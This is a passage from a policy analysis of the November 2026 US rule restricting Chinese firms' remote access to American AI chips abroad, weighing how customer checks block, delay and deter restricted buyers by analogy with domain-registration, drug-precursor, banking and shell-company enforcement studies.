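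New spam registrations under .cn nearly disappeared within days. Much of the fall came just before the announcement, and Liu and colleagues suspected that some spammers had inside knowledge. In the same period, registrations surged under .ru, the Russian ending, which these spammers had rarely used before. From mid-January 2010, about a month after the new rules took effect, spam registrations under .ru matched the earlier level under .cn.

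Spammers kept advertising .cn sites for about six weeks, apparently using up names they had already registered, then switched to .ru names within a single week in late January. The total volume of spam did not change. Liu and colleagues also studied a 2010 agreement by eNom, a large American registrar, to take down the names of rogue online pharmacies. They again found that activity moved elsewhere but did not fall appreciably overall, which they blamed on the low cost of switching and the easy availability of alternatives.

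Judged only by its own figures, CNNIC blocked access very effectively. We cannot tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the identity papers, because the price and the limits on registration changed at almost the same time. The price rise from 15 cents to $10 may have mattered as much as the paperwork to a spammer who needed thousands of domain names.

The stockpile has a rough parallel in AI, because a developer that loses its cluster still has its trained models, and its products may show no effect for some time. The developer may also use any notice period to finish a training run. The November rule's 90-day period for existing services is much longer than CNNIC's three days.

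The comparison fails on supply. One domain name is nearly as good as another for a spammer, and the Russian registry could create as many as anyone wanted at almost no cost. Nobody can produce a thousand H200s on request, so a developer refused by one provider has to find another with enough connected chips free, and other customers may have reserved them. Moving would probably take longer than the month that spammers needed, though we can't estimate how much longer from the .cn figures.

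Control over the alternatives also differs. CNNIC had no power over .ru, whereas American export rules can apply to American chips in a data center in Malaysia or Brazil. If a government can make the same demand of nearly every provider that has good chips, blocked customers can move elsewhere much less easily than spammers did. They could still use computing power beyond that government's reach, especially chips that China makes for itself.

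### The November 2026 rule as a blocking rule

The November rule covers much of what NSTAC's experts thought a check on American providers would miss. It applies to foreign data centers in any country, so a buyer cannot avoid it by going to another country. A covered American chip remains under the rule even when it is built into a foreign-made server because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the usual exemption for goods with only a small share of American content does not apply. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, including access through resellers, and it treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese.

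The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given governments a reason to cooperate as well. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the consequences it lists include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export-control system. In the example of the ten providers above, the American government is trying to make sure that no provider has a refusal rate of zero.

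The size threshold exempts small clusters, but probably only a little of the total capacity. An H100 has the same total processing performance as an H200, so a data center can rent about 757 of them to restricted companies without a license. To stay exempt, the 2.8 million H100 equivalents forecast for the end of 2027 would have to be spread across about 3,700 separate, unlinked data centers. China's largest developers could hardly maintain close to their expected foreign capacity by renting from exempt clusters.

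A smaller developer might manage with the computing power the threshold permits. The rule also does not add together what one company rents from unconnected operators. This matters more for running large models than for training them, because training works poorly when the chips are far apart.

The rule also seems not to cover chips rented inside the United States or commercial recommender systems, although the chips that run those systems can also train other models. The number of buyers the rule blocks will depend partly on how many licenses BIS grants.

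No one yet knows what share of disguised buyers, such as well-prepared front companies, will pass the ownership checks that data centers must carry out. By early December 2026, the rule requiring these checks had been in force for about two weeks, too short a time to produce evidence.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security is more modest in one respect, since it expects the restrictions to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, which could mean less than stopping them.

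The affected companies also expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, Chan reports. Alibaba warned that the rule might affect some of its plans for data centers abroad. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, thought it would cut off a huge portion of Chinese firms' access to compute. A company that could easily get around the rule would have little need to warn investors of delays, though executives have their own reasons for what they tell investors.

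The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement would widen the American lead in compute in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. That scenario combines enforcement on remote access with action against chip smuggling and an end to licenses for selling H200s to China, so the remote-access rule would account for only part of the effect. If Chinese firms lost the third of their compute that the Institute for Progress expected them to rent abroad, and American compute stayed the same, a 6:1 lead would become roughly 9:1. This calculation assumes that blocking is perfect and that Chinese firms do not replace the lost compute, and the two organizations may not count compute in the same way.

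The main reason to expect the effect of blocking access to shrink is that Chinese chips could replace American ones. Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" the H200, which leaves Chinese chips as the obvious substitute. Lau expects all Chinese companies to depend on them in the longer run, and analysts in China told Chan that the American controls would speed up the shift. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium Group estimates an American lead of 17 to 1 in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. Strict controls would still make a difference in the second case, since Rhodium puts the lead at 3 to 1 if the United States instead lets Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies.

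Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is more muddled than either policy, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House may keep the government from committing to either. Uneven enforcement would be a particular problem for blocking. If the government pressed only some countries hard, restricted buyers would have good reason to look for providers in the others.

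## Raising the cost of access and delaying it

A restricted buyer that gets past a check, or finds a provider that doesn't make one, usually still pays more, loses time, gets fewer or more scattered chips, or risks being suddenly cut off by the provider. The buyer's-payoff model covered only money and time. All four burdens are greater for a developer who trains a large model for months than for someone who needs the chips for an afternoon.

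### Four burdens of a leaky check

An intermediary that takes the risk of serving a restricted buyer will charge for it, and a front company needs directors, premises and accounts. Prices outside the legal market can be very high. In early November 2026, shortly before the new rule, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million. That price is for buying the hardware and also reflects a general chip shortage, so it is weak evidence of how much customer checks add to the price of a rental.

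A markup on chip-hours adds up over a long training run. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, 758 H200s cost about $10 million for six months, and a 50 percent markup adds $5 million. Short tasks cost so little that a markup hardly matters. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, in tests on a simulated company network, one long attack attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Forming a front company would cost far more than that, but a buyer with a small task seldom needs one, because an ordinary account or a downloaded model will do.

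Customer checks may also delay a developer, and lost time is harder to recover than money. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of data, bound for a data center where their employer had rented about 300 servers. Their colleagues at home had started preparing eight weeks earlier, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). Chinese companies were going abroad to get around limits on chip exports, not because of customer checks, but the preparation time gives a rough idea of how long it takes to move a large job. A developer may face a similar delay each time a provider turns it away. A refusal delays small jobs much less, since someone who needs eight chips for an afternoon can usually rent them elsewhere the same day.

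A buyer may also have to settle for fewer chips, or for several small clusters in different places. During training, the chips constantly exchange results, so a slow connection holds up all of them. Four separate clusters of 700 chips can run four experiments at once, but they cannot easily work as one cluster of 2,800. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes that growth mainly to larger single systems, some with more than 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Buyers who fall back on computing inside China have much less capacity to draw on. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch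 AI's *AI data centers*.

Training a model on scattered chips is easier than it used to be, because part of modern training resembles ordinary use of a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results, and the attempts can run in separate places. Short tasks are even easier to split up.

The risk of being cut off grows with the length of the job. If a provider has a 10 percent chance each month of discovering its customer's real identity and closing the account, a one-day job has a more than 99 percent chance of finishing uninterrupted, but a six-month run has only about a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶). Developers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which they can resume. They need checkpoints anyway, because one failed chip can interrupt a run that uses thousands of chips. After a closure, a developer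 with checkpoints loses only the time it takes to set up elsewhere. If that takes two months, a six-month run loses about 1.2 months on average (0.6 closures at two months each).

### Early signs from the November rule

The November 2026 rule is already imposing some of these burdens, though after about two weeks most of the evidence comes from press reports. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, that they will not supply any company that rents capacity to Chinese firms. This goes further than the rule, which allows rentals below its threshold, so a Chinese company that planned to stay below the threshold may lose its capacity too.

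Huxiu writes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reportedly gave up a $150 million lease on B300 chips in Indonesia, and that lenders froze loans to some data center projects in Southeast Asia. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or canceled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That total doesn't separate delays from cancellations, which makes it less useful. Even after a cancellation, the buyer may lease compute elsewhere and lose only time.

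A week before the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese firms were trying to get in ahead of it by asking data center operators about reserving capacity. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out that the three sources were anonymous. Reservations would help these firms less than stockpiled .cn names helped spammers, because existing services will also need a license once the grace period ends. But a developer could still do a large training run before then. Running continuously at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 10,000 H200s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, about 1.5 times the estimated total for training GPT-4.

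It will be hard to tell how much of any later delay comes from the rule. Moonshot had already stopped accepting new subscribers after it released Kimi K3, because it was short of compute. DeepSeek trains in China and used about 1,000 Huawei chips for the later stages of training its V4-Pro model, so a delay to its next model might have nothing to do with foreign cloud providers.

### What phishers do when registration costs more

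The best source of evidence on how abusers respond to small costs is again the market for domain names. Phishers set up fake websites to steal passwords and, like spammers, constantly need new names. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2024) examined what attracts phishers to some sellers of domain names and not others. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, paid for the study.

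Nosyk and colleagues began with 534,000 web addresses from three lists of phishing sites, covering August 2023 to January 2024. They removed sites that seemed to have been hacked, which left about 28,000 domain names that criminals had apparently registered themselves. The final sample was the 14,474 of these for which the researchers had data on the seller. It covered 31 registrars and 165 domain endings, such as .com and .top. They also sampled about 15,400 ordinary domain names for comparison.

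Nosyk and colleagues collected 73 features of the registrars and domain endings. Some described the offer, such as prices, discounts and payment methods. Others described checks before the sale, such as whether the registrar confirmed an email address. The features also covered how quickly a domain went offline after it appeared on a blocklist. They then merged the most relevant features into 14 measures and ran a regression on 1,066 pairs of registrar and ending. The regression estimates how the number of phishing domains varies with each measure when the other 13 stay the same.

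| Difference between registrars or endings | Associated difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Discount larger by one dollar | 49% more |
| Registration price lower by one dollar | 6.6% more |
| Customers can register domains or open accounts automatically through software | 401% more |
| Strict restrictions on who can register | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |

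The 49 percent increase in phishing domains is the regression's estimate for discounts, although the abstract describes it as the result of a one-dollar reduction in registration fees. A registration price one dollar lower is associated with only 6.6 percent more phishing domains. Registrars that advertise big discounts may also attract phishers for other reasons, so the 49 percent figure is a poor guide to what would happen if a registrar raised its price by a dollar.

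These figures are observational. Nosyk and colleagues compared existing registrars, and a registrar with strict checks may differ from a lax one in many other ways. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) cautions that the percentages are correlations and do not show that any one feature causes abuse by itself. The regression also does not show whether a phisher who avoids a strict registrar gives up or goes to another one.

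The 14 measures behind the 63 percent figure do not include the total number of domains that a registrar sells under an ending, so endings with strict restrictions may have fewer phishing domains partly because they have fewer domains of any kind. When Nosyk and colleagues compared phishing domains with ordinary ones, strict restrictions lowered the odds that a domain was malicious by only about 19 percent. ICANN says the restrictions did not appear to deter legitimate customers, but Nosyk and colleagues thought they might put off people who wanted to register quickly.

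How well a registry carries out its checks also matters a great deal. ICANN notes that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require proof of identity, yet .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused domain endings. New .cn spam registrations nearly disappeared in the winter of 2009–10, but this evidently did not protect .cn permanently.

Even if higher costs cause phishers to register fewer domains, a state-backed AI developer would probably react less. Nearly half of the phishing domains in the sample cost $2 or less, and they lasted only about an hour on average after appearing on a blocklist. A phisher therefore has to keep buying, and another dollar raises the price of those cheap names by at least half. An AI developer makes one large purchase and expects to use the resulting model for months. If the rent on 758 H200s doubled, the developer would pay about $5 million more per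 quarter. Chan reports that Alibaba's capital spending was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The extra rent would be less than 0.1 percent of that. A government laboratory may be even less sensitive to price, because it doesn't need to earn the money back.

Small AI companies fall in between. A start-up that has to raise money for every large run could drop a project if the project's cost rose by half. But for the developers who most worry the US government, money is likely to be the smallest of the four burdens, and a check that only raises their bills will not slow them much.

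### How long a disruption lasts

In mid-1995 the United States government shut down two companies that seem to have supplied more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug. The disruption was sudden enough for economists to measure how the illegal supply recovered. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and drug use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent.

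The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests took longer, but were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Anyone tracking only the price would have thought the disruption was over after four months, when buyers were still getting a much weaker drug. The same could happen with compute if the price of a chip-hour returned to its old level while restricted buyers could get only older or badly connected chips.

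Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The operation made the drug scarcer and reduced harm to users' health for a while, but did not noticeably reduce the other harms associated with it.

The closest parallel in compute would be the loss of one or two large intermediaries that supply many restricted buyers, which is more drastic than an identity check at a single provider. Recovery could well be slower than it was for methamphetamine, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, while methamphetamine producers needed new sources of a fairly common chemical. But chips that restricted buyers already own keep working for years, whereas a precursor is used up in production.

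The American operation probably benefited from a concentrated market. In the Czech Republic, where many people made methamphetamine on a small scale, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that precursor controls did not clearly reduce arrests or poisonings, and organized crime became more involved. Large AI clusters are more like the American case, since few companies operate them. The market for small numbers of rented chips looks more like the Czech one, and strict checks there might only shift business to better organized intermediaries.

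### What three months are worth

The value of delaying a developer depends on how fast its rivals advance. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If available compute grows at that pace, it increases by a factor of 2^(d/9) during a delay of d months. After a three-month delay, the developer's rivals can get about 26 percent more compute than they could when the developer wanted to start.

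The total stock of chips is a closer measure of what developers can use than quarterly sales are. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is equivalent to 1.27-fold in three months, almost the same factor as for sales. Some parts of the industry have grown faster, such as OpenAI, whose computing power has grown roughly fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate.

| Growth of compute | 1 month's delay | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
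|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 9 months (AI chips sold) | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| Doubling every 7 months (largest single site) | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 3.28 |
| Fourfold a year (OpenAI) | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The same delay mattered more a few years ago. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so a three-month delay then made a 1.57-fold difference. If growth slows further, each month of delay will matter less.

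The formula can also convert lost capacity into lost time. A developer that loses a third of its compute has to multiply what remains by 1.5 to recover, which takes a little over five months at a doubling every nine months. For a large developer, losing access to a big foreign cluster may therefore do more damage than waiting three months for it.

A factor of 1.26 is modest in a race between countries. If all Chinese compute arrived three months later, the American lead in compute, which Rhodium Group estimates at 6:1, would grow to about 7.6:1, and it would stay there only if the delay persisted. If a check delays only one contract by three months and the buyer's later purchases arrive on time, the buyer's compute returns to its earlier path. To keep a developer permanently behind, checks have to slow each new purchase, or the chips it gets have to stay worse than its rivals'.

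A three-month delay can matter much more to a company racing a competitor or to a project with a fixed deadline. If the worry is that someone will use a model to cause harm, the value of the delay depends on how much safer potential victims can make themselves in that time, which has little to do with the growth of compute.

### Using the time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the most advanced ones. During that time, people can see what malicious users will soon be able to do and prepare for it. They might help power companies and hospitals improve their security against cyberattacks, and prepare for biological weapons by stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks.

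Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious users, partly by tracking advanced chips. She agreed the danger was serious but thought access controls could not hold it off indefinitely. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. Toner writes that a high-end gaming chip can often handle a task that needed a world-class cluster only a couple of years earlier.

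She therefore distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier (the most advanced models at any given time) and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Customer checks on very large clusters suit the frontier, because developing the best model still takes a great deal of compute, but they suit a fixed capability badly, because the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10,000 H200s for three months, and that the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds each year (an illustrative rate). After about two years and four months, a developer could train such a model in three months on fewer than 758 H200s, roughly the threshold in the November rule. Halving the threshold would gain the government less than eight months and bring many more ordinary customers under the rule.

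This objection rules out any plan to keep a capability away from everyone forever. Delay can still be useful, and Toner herself favors limited efforts to postpone the date when a dangerous capability becomes widely available. She adds that better forecasting also gives people more time to prepare, because they can start sooner. The reports on large training runs that some customer-check schemes require could improve forecasting.

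Toner admits that adaptation may fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or hospitals and power companies might take too long to change their systems. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had earlier argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply. They presented adaptation as a complement to such controls, and one of them, Lennart Heim, had proposed customer checks for compute with Egan in 2023.

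The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models gives a rough idea of how long the buffer is now. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so no provider can take them back. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. For cyber skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months in October, so it is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking.

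The estimated lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make a model look better than it is. Private benchmarks therefore probably measure the buffer better, and they suggest that defenders have somewhat more time than the headline figures imply.

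A buyer who only wants to use a capable model can wait for an open one instead of seeking a large cluster from a compute provider, so a check can delay that buyer by no more than the lag. Customer checks can also lengthen the lag if they slow the companies that release open models. Several of the leading ones, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are Chinese and therefore restricted buyers under the November rule. If the rule set all of them back by three months and nothing else changed, a lag of four to seven months would become seven to ten. That would be a large gain for defenders, although the same delay changes the balance of compute only modestly. One reason to expect a smaller effect is that DeepSeek trains in China.

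There is less evidence on whether defenders use the time. In July AISI reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had urged organizations to strengthen their basic security and adopt AI-based defenses, but this doesn't show that organizations have done so. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is somewhat reassuring, but a survey of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies, and it can't show whether better defenses were responsible for the lack of a detectable increase.

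For some threats, the time defenders have is much shorter than any delay in renting chips. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Checks on large customers would not detect spending that small, and the model is already free to download. Defenders can gain time here only by getting updates to users faster.

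## Deterring customers and providers through legal risk

A higher price or a longer wait discourages a buyer during the attempt. Punishment comes later, often after the buyer has used the compute, so it deters only those who expect to be caught and punished. Customer checks can make punishment seem more likely to customers, who have to make statements about themselves, and to providers, which have to answer for the customers they accept. Providers are usually easier to deter because they own buildings and chips that a government can find.

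### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a would-be offender compares the expected result of committing a crime with that of doing something else. If the crime brings in Y, the punishment costs f and the chance of conviction is p, the expected value of the crime is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U is the value the offender puts on a given amount of money. For an offender who cares only about the average result, this comes to Y − pf, so only the product of the chance and the penalty matters. A 20 percent chance of losing $20 million deters exactly as well as a 40 percent chance of losing $10 million. Becker pointed out that a government can raise a fine at almost no cost, whereas catching more offenders takes police and courts. On this reasoning alone, rare but heavy punishment looks like a bargain.

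Later evidence does not support relying on heavy punishment. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Certainty here means mainly the chance that the police will catch an offender. Making long prison sentences even longer seemed to add little deterrence.

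Nagin's evidence comes mostly from street crime, and few burglars know what sentence they face. Severity may matter more for cloud companies because their lawyers know the maximum fine. But a front company can lose only what it has. If a court can seize $5 million from it and the chance of punishment is 20 percent, its expected loss is $1 million, whether the fine is $20 million or $200 million. Doubling the chance of punishment doubles the expected loss. Slow investigations also weaken a heavy penalty. For a company that discounts the future at 20 percent a year, a $20 million fine three years from now is equivalent to a fine of about $11.6 million today.

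### Which buyers have reason to be afraid

Fear of punishment will stop a restricted buyer only if investigators can identify the buyer, the law can reach it, it knows both of these things, and it has more to lose than to gain. The table applies these four conditions to three kinds of buyer.

| Buyer | Can investigators identify it? | Can the law reach it? | Does it know the risk? | Does it have more to lose than to gain? |
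|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational company | Usually | Yes, through its subsidiaries, suppliers and bank accounts | Yes | Usually |
| Director of a front company | Often, if the name is real | Only in a country that cooperates | Not always | Yes, if an arrest is likely |
| Foreign intelligence service | Sometimes | Hardly ever | Yes | Rarely |

A multinational company is the easiest of these to deter. It may badly want a hidden cluster, but it sells products in many countries and buys parts from American suppliers, and it could lose much of that business if caught. It also has trouble keeping the secret, because a large training run involves many engineers, any of whom could later talk to investigators. The company is harder to deter if it has already lost its American business or if its own government promises to cover its losses.

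Prison is a serious threat to the director of a front company, whose name goes on the forms, and unlike a fine, it does not depend on how much money the company has. But some directors sign papers for a small fee and may not understand what they are risking. Others live where American authorities cannot arrest them. In a case over servers allegedly diverted to China, the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) lists one defendant as awaiting trial and two as fugitives. Fugitives still have to avoid any country that might hand them over, which matters more to a businessman with foreign customers than to someone who never leaves home.

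An intelligence service has little to fear from a foreign court. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them appears to have stood trial. The service may fear exposure, though, which can embarrass its government and reveal its methods. It also needs help from company directors, resellers, data center staff and others to rent a large cluster. Prosecutors may be able to deter those helpers even if they can't deter the service. Helpers who are only somewhat afraid may ask for more money, which would raise the cost of the operation.

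### False statements as offenses

When a cloud provider asks who owns a company and what it wants the chips for, a restricted buyer has to tell the truth, give up or make a false statement. The false statement can be a crime even when renting the chips is not. It is also often easier to prove than an offense that depends on what the buyer meant to do with a model, because prosecutors can compare a signed form with the facts.

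US law offers several ways to punish a customer who lies. A knowingly false statement to a federal agency can bring five years in prison. The export regulations also forbid false statements to the government "indirectly through any other person" in connection with an export, which could cover a customer whose false answers end up in a provider's license application. A lie told only to a private company is harder to classify but may be wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains a contract through a material lie can be guilty of federal fraud without intending to cause the other side financial loss. A restricted buyer that lies to get cloud service could therefore face a fraud charge even if it pays its bill in full.

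Fraud law can extend the reach of export controls into countries that do not enforce them. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But an American rule had led sellers to require buyers to state where servers were going, and Singapore could prosecute anyone who lied. Between February 2025 and July 2026, its prosecutors charged four people and four companies with offenses that included fraud by false representation in buying servers. Each offense carries up to 20 years in prison.

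These cases concern hardware purchases, but the reasoning should also apply to rentals, because a rental contract can require the customer to make the same statements. Requiring these statements won't deter a customer who can make them truthfully. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad under its own name, so prosecutors would have had nothing to charge if it had given that name on a form.

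### Making providers police their customers

When a government cannot frighten the buyer, it can threaten the company whose help the buyer needs. The law professor Reinier Kraakman worked out when this makes sense in *Gatekeepers* (1986), an article about accountants, lawyers and others who can stop wrongdoing by withholding their cooperation. He gave four conditions:

- Penalties that the government could realistically impose on the wrongdoers do not deter serious misconduct.
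- The intermediary has too little reason of its own to stop the misconduct.
- The intermediary can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can lead the intermediary to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Compute providers fit most of this description. American courts cannot reach many restricted buyers, and a provider with unused capacity has a commercial reason to accept them. For large clusters, checking a customer costs little relative to the value of the contract, though it would cost too much for an account worth $20 a month. Kraakman also distinguished intermediaries that can only turn people away from those that can monitor a continuing relationship. A compute provider can do both, because it controls the chips throughout the contract.

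The condition about reliability is the hardest to meet. A restricted buyer looks for the provider most willing to cooperate, and some providers may exist mainly to serve such buyers. Liability gives careful companies more reason to refuse, but this does not help if the buyer can find a corrupt one. As the calculation for ten providers showed, one careless company can undo most of the work of the other nine.

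The government can also apply Kraakman's idea to cloud companies' own suppliers and lenders. A small cloud company may ignore the risk of prosecution, but it still needs chips, a loan and a building. The chip sellers and lenders that reportedly pulled back after the November rule have more to lose than the small companies they serve. They may also be unsure what the rule permits, and so turn away lawful business.

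### The Bank of Boston penalty

American banks were an early example of what a penalty can do. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to report large cash transactions, but for about 15 years many did so carelessly or not at all. In February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks. It paid a fine of $500,000, or about 0.04 percent of the cash involved.

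The fine was small, but the case led to congressional hearings and bad publicity. Dozens of other banks checked their own records and reported the violations they found. Later that year the Treasury fined Crocker National Bank $2.25 million for similar failures. Banks filed fewer than a million currency reports in 1984, but several million a year by the end of the decade.

This fits Nagin's emphasis on certainty. A $500,000 penalty could not have frightened a large bank by itself, but the case showed that prosecutors would enforce a duty that banks had treated as a formality. The case was not the only cause of the increase. Congress made money laundering a separate crime in 1986 and raised the penalties, and regulators began to examine banks more closely. The number of reports also measures only how banks behaved, since they can file many more reports, some of them useless, without deterring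 any launderers.

The comparison with banks holds fairly well for large American cloud companies, which also have reputations to protect and are within reach of regulators, but it is weaker for a small data center operator abroad. It also depends on what an inspector can see. An examiner could compare a bank's cash shipments with the reports it had filed and find the gaps. An inspector can tell from a compute provider's files that it skipped a check, but may find nothing wrong in them if the provider accepted a well-disguised front company.

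### What company-formation agents do when asked for anonymity

Law firms and specialized agents sell shell companies, which have a legal identity but little or no business of their own. International standards call for identifying the people who control these companies, which agents are supposed to do by collecting identity documents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether agents followed the rules. They posed by email as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to form a company, limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their ownership confidential. They sent 7,466 requests to 3,773 agents in 182 countries.

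The researchers randomly assigned different emails to the agents, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. Some emails came from a low-risk customer, for comparison. Others suggested a link to terrorism or a risk of corruption, for example because the customer came from a highly corrupt country and worked in government procurement. Some described the international rules or mentioned penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra to avoid the paperwork.

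Of the agents that replied, 48 percent did not ask for certified copies of identity documents, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. One agent told a customer whose profile suggested terrorist financing, "We can do that for an extra $25." Agents were less likely to reply to riskier customers, so these percentages leave out some agents who refused by not replying. But the agents who did reply asked riskier customers for certified documents less often than they asked ordinary customers.

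Agents were no more likely to follow the rules when an email mentioned them, even if it also mentioned penalties. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by the research network EGAP, reports that compliance fell when emails mentioned penalties. A chapter of the team's later book, also called *Global Shell Games*, concludes that the threat of penalties can "backfire". Offering a premium sharply reduced the share of agents that asked for certified documents.

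This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because the researchers changed what a customer wrote about penalties, not the agent's actual chance of punishment. An agent who had never heard of a prosecution had no reason to act differently because a stranger mentioned one. A customer who brings up penalties while asking for secrecy may also sound like someone who knows how to avoid trouble. The United States did not license or regulate these agents at the time. EGAP reports that only 9 of the 1,722 agents in the separate American sample asked for proper identification.

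The differences between countries are more encouraging. Several countries that regulate agents had nearly perfect records, and agents in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Allred, Findley and colleagues, who studied 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found better compliance in tax havens, where firms responded to mentions of international law. One plausible explanation is that officials there inspect agents, which gives agents more reason to comply than an email mentioning the rules. But the regulations were not randomly assigned, and countries that regulate agents may differ in other ways.

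The results are directly relevant to compute because a restricted buyer may apply for an account through a shell company. They are a less certain guide to how compute providers behave. An agent earns a few hundred or a few thousand dollars from each company and may never hear from the customer again, while a large provider keeps the customer for months and can afford a compliance department. But compute contracts also involve much more money, so if $25 can tempt an agent, a struggling data center may be tempted by a 50 percent markup on a $10 million contract.

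### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the best-known provider suspected of serving customers that American rules are meant to exclude. Neither the United States nor Singapore had publicly charged the company itself with a crime by December 8, 2026. Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

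The two governments have confirmed the outline of their investigations. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) says that Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead.

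Singapore's police had been investigating separately since February 2025. They suspected that companies had made false declarations when buying servers, which passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and they gave her a warning and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, and none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

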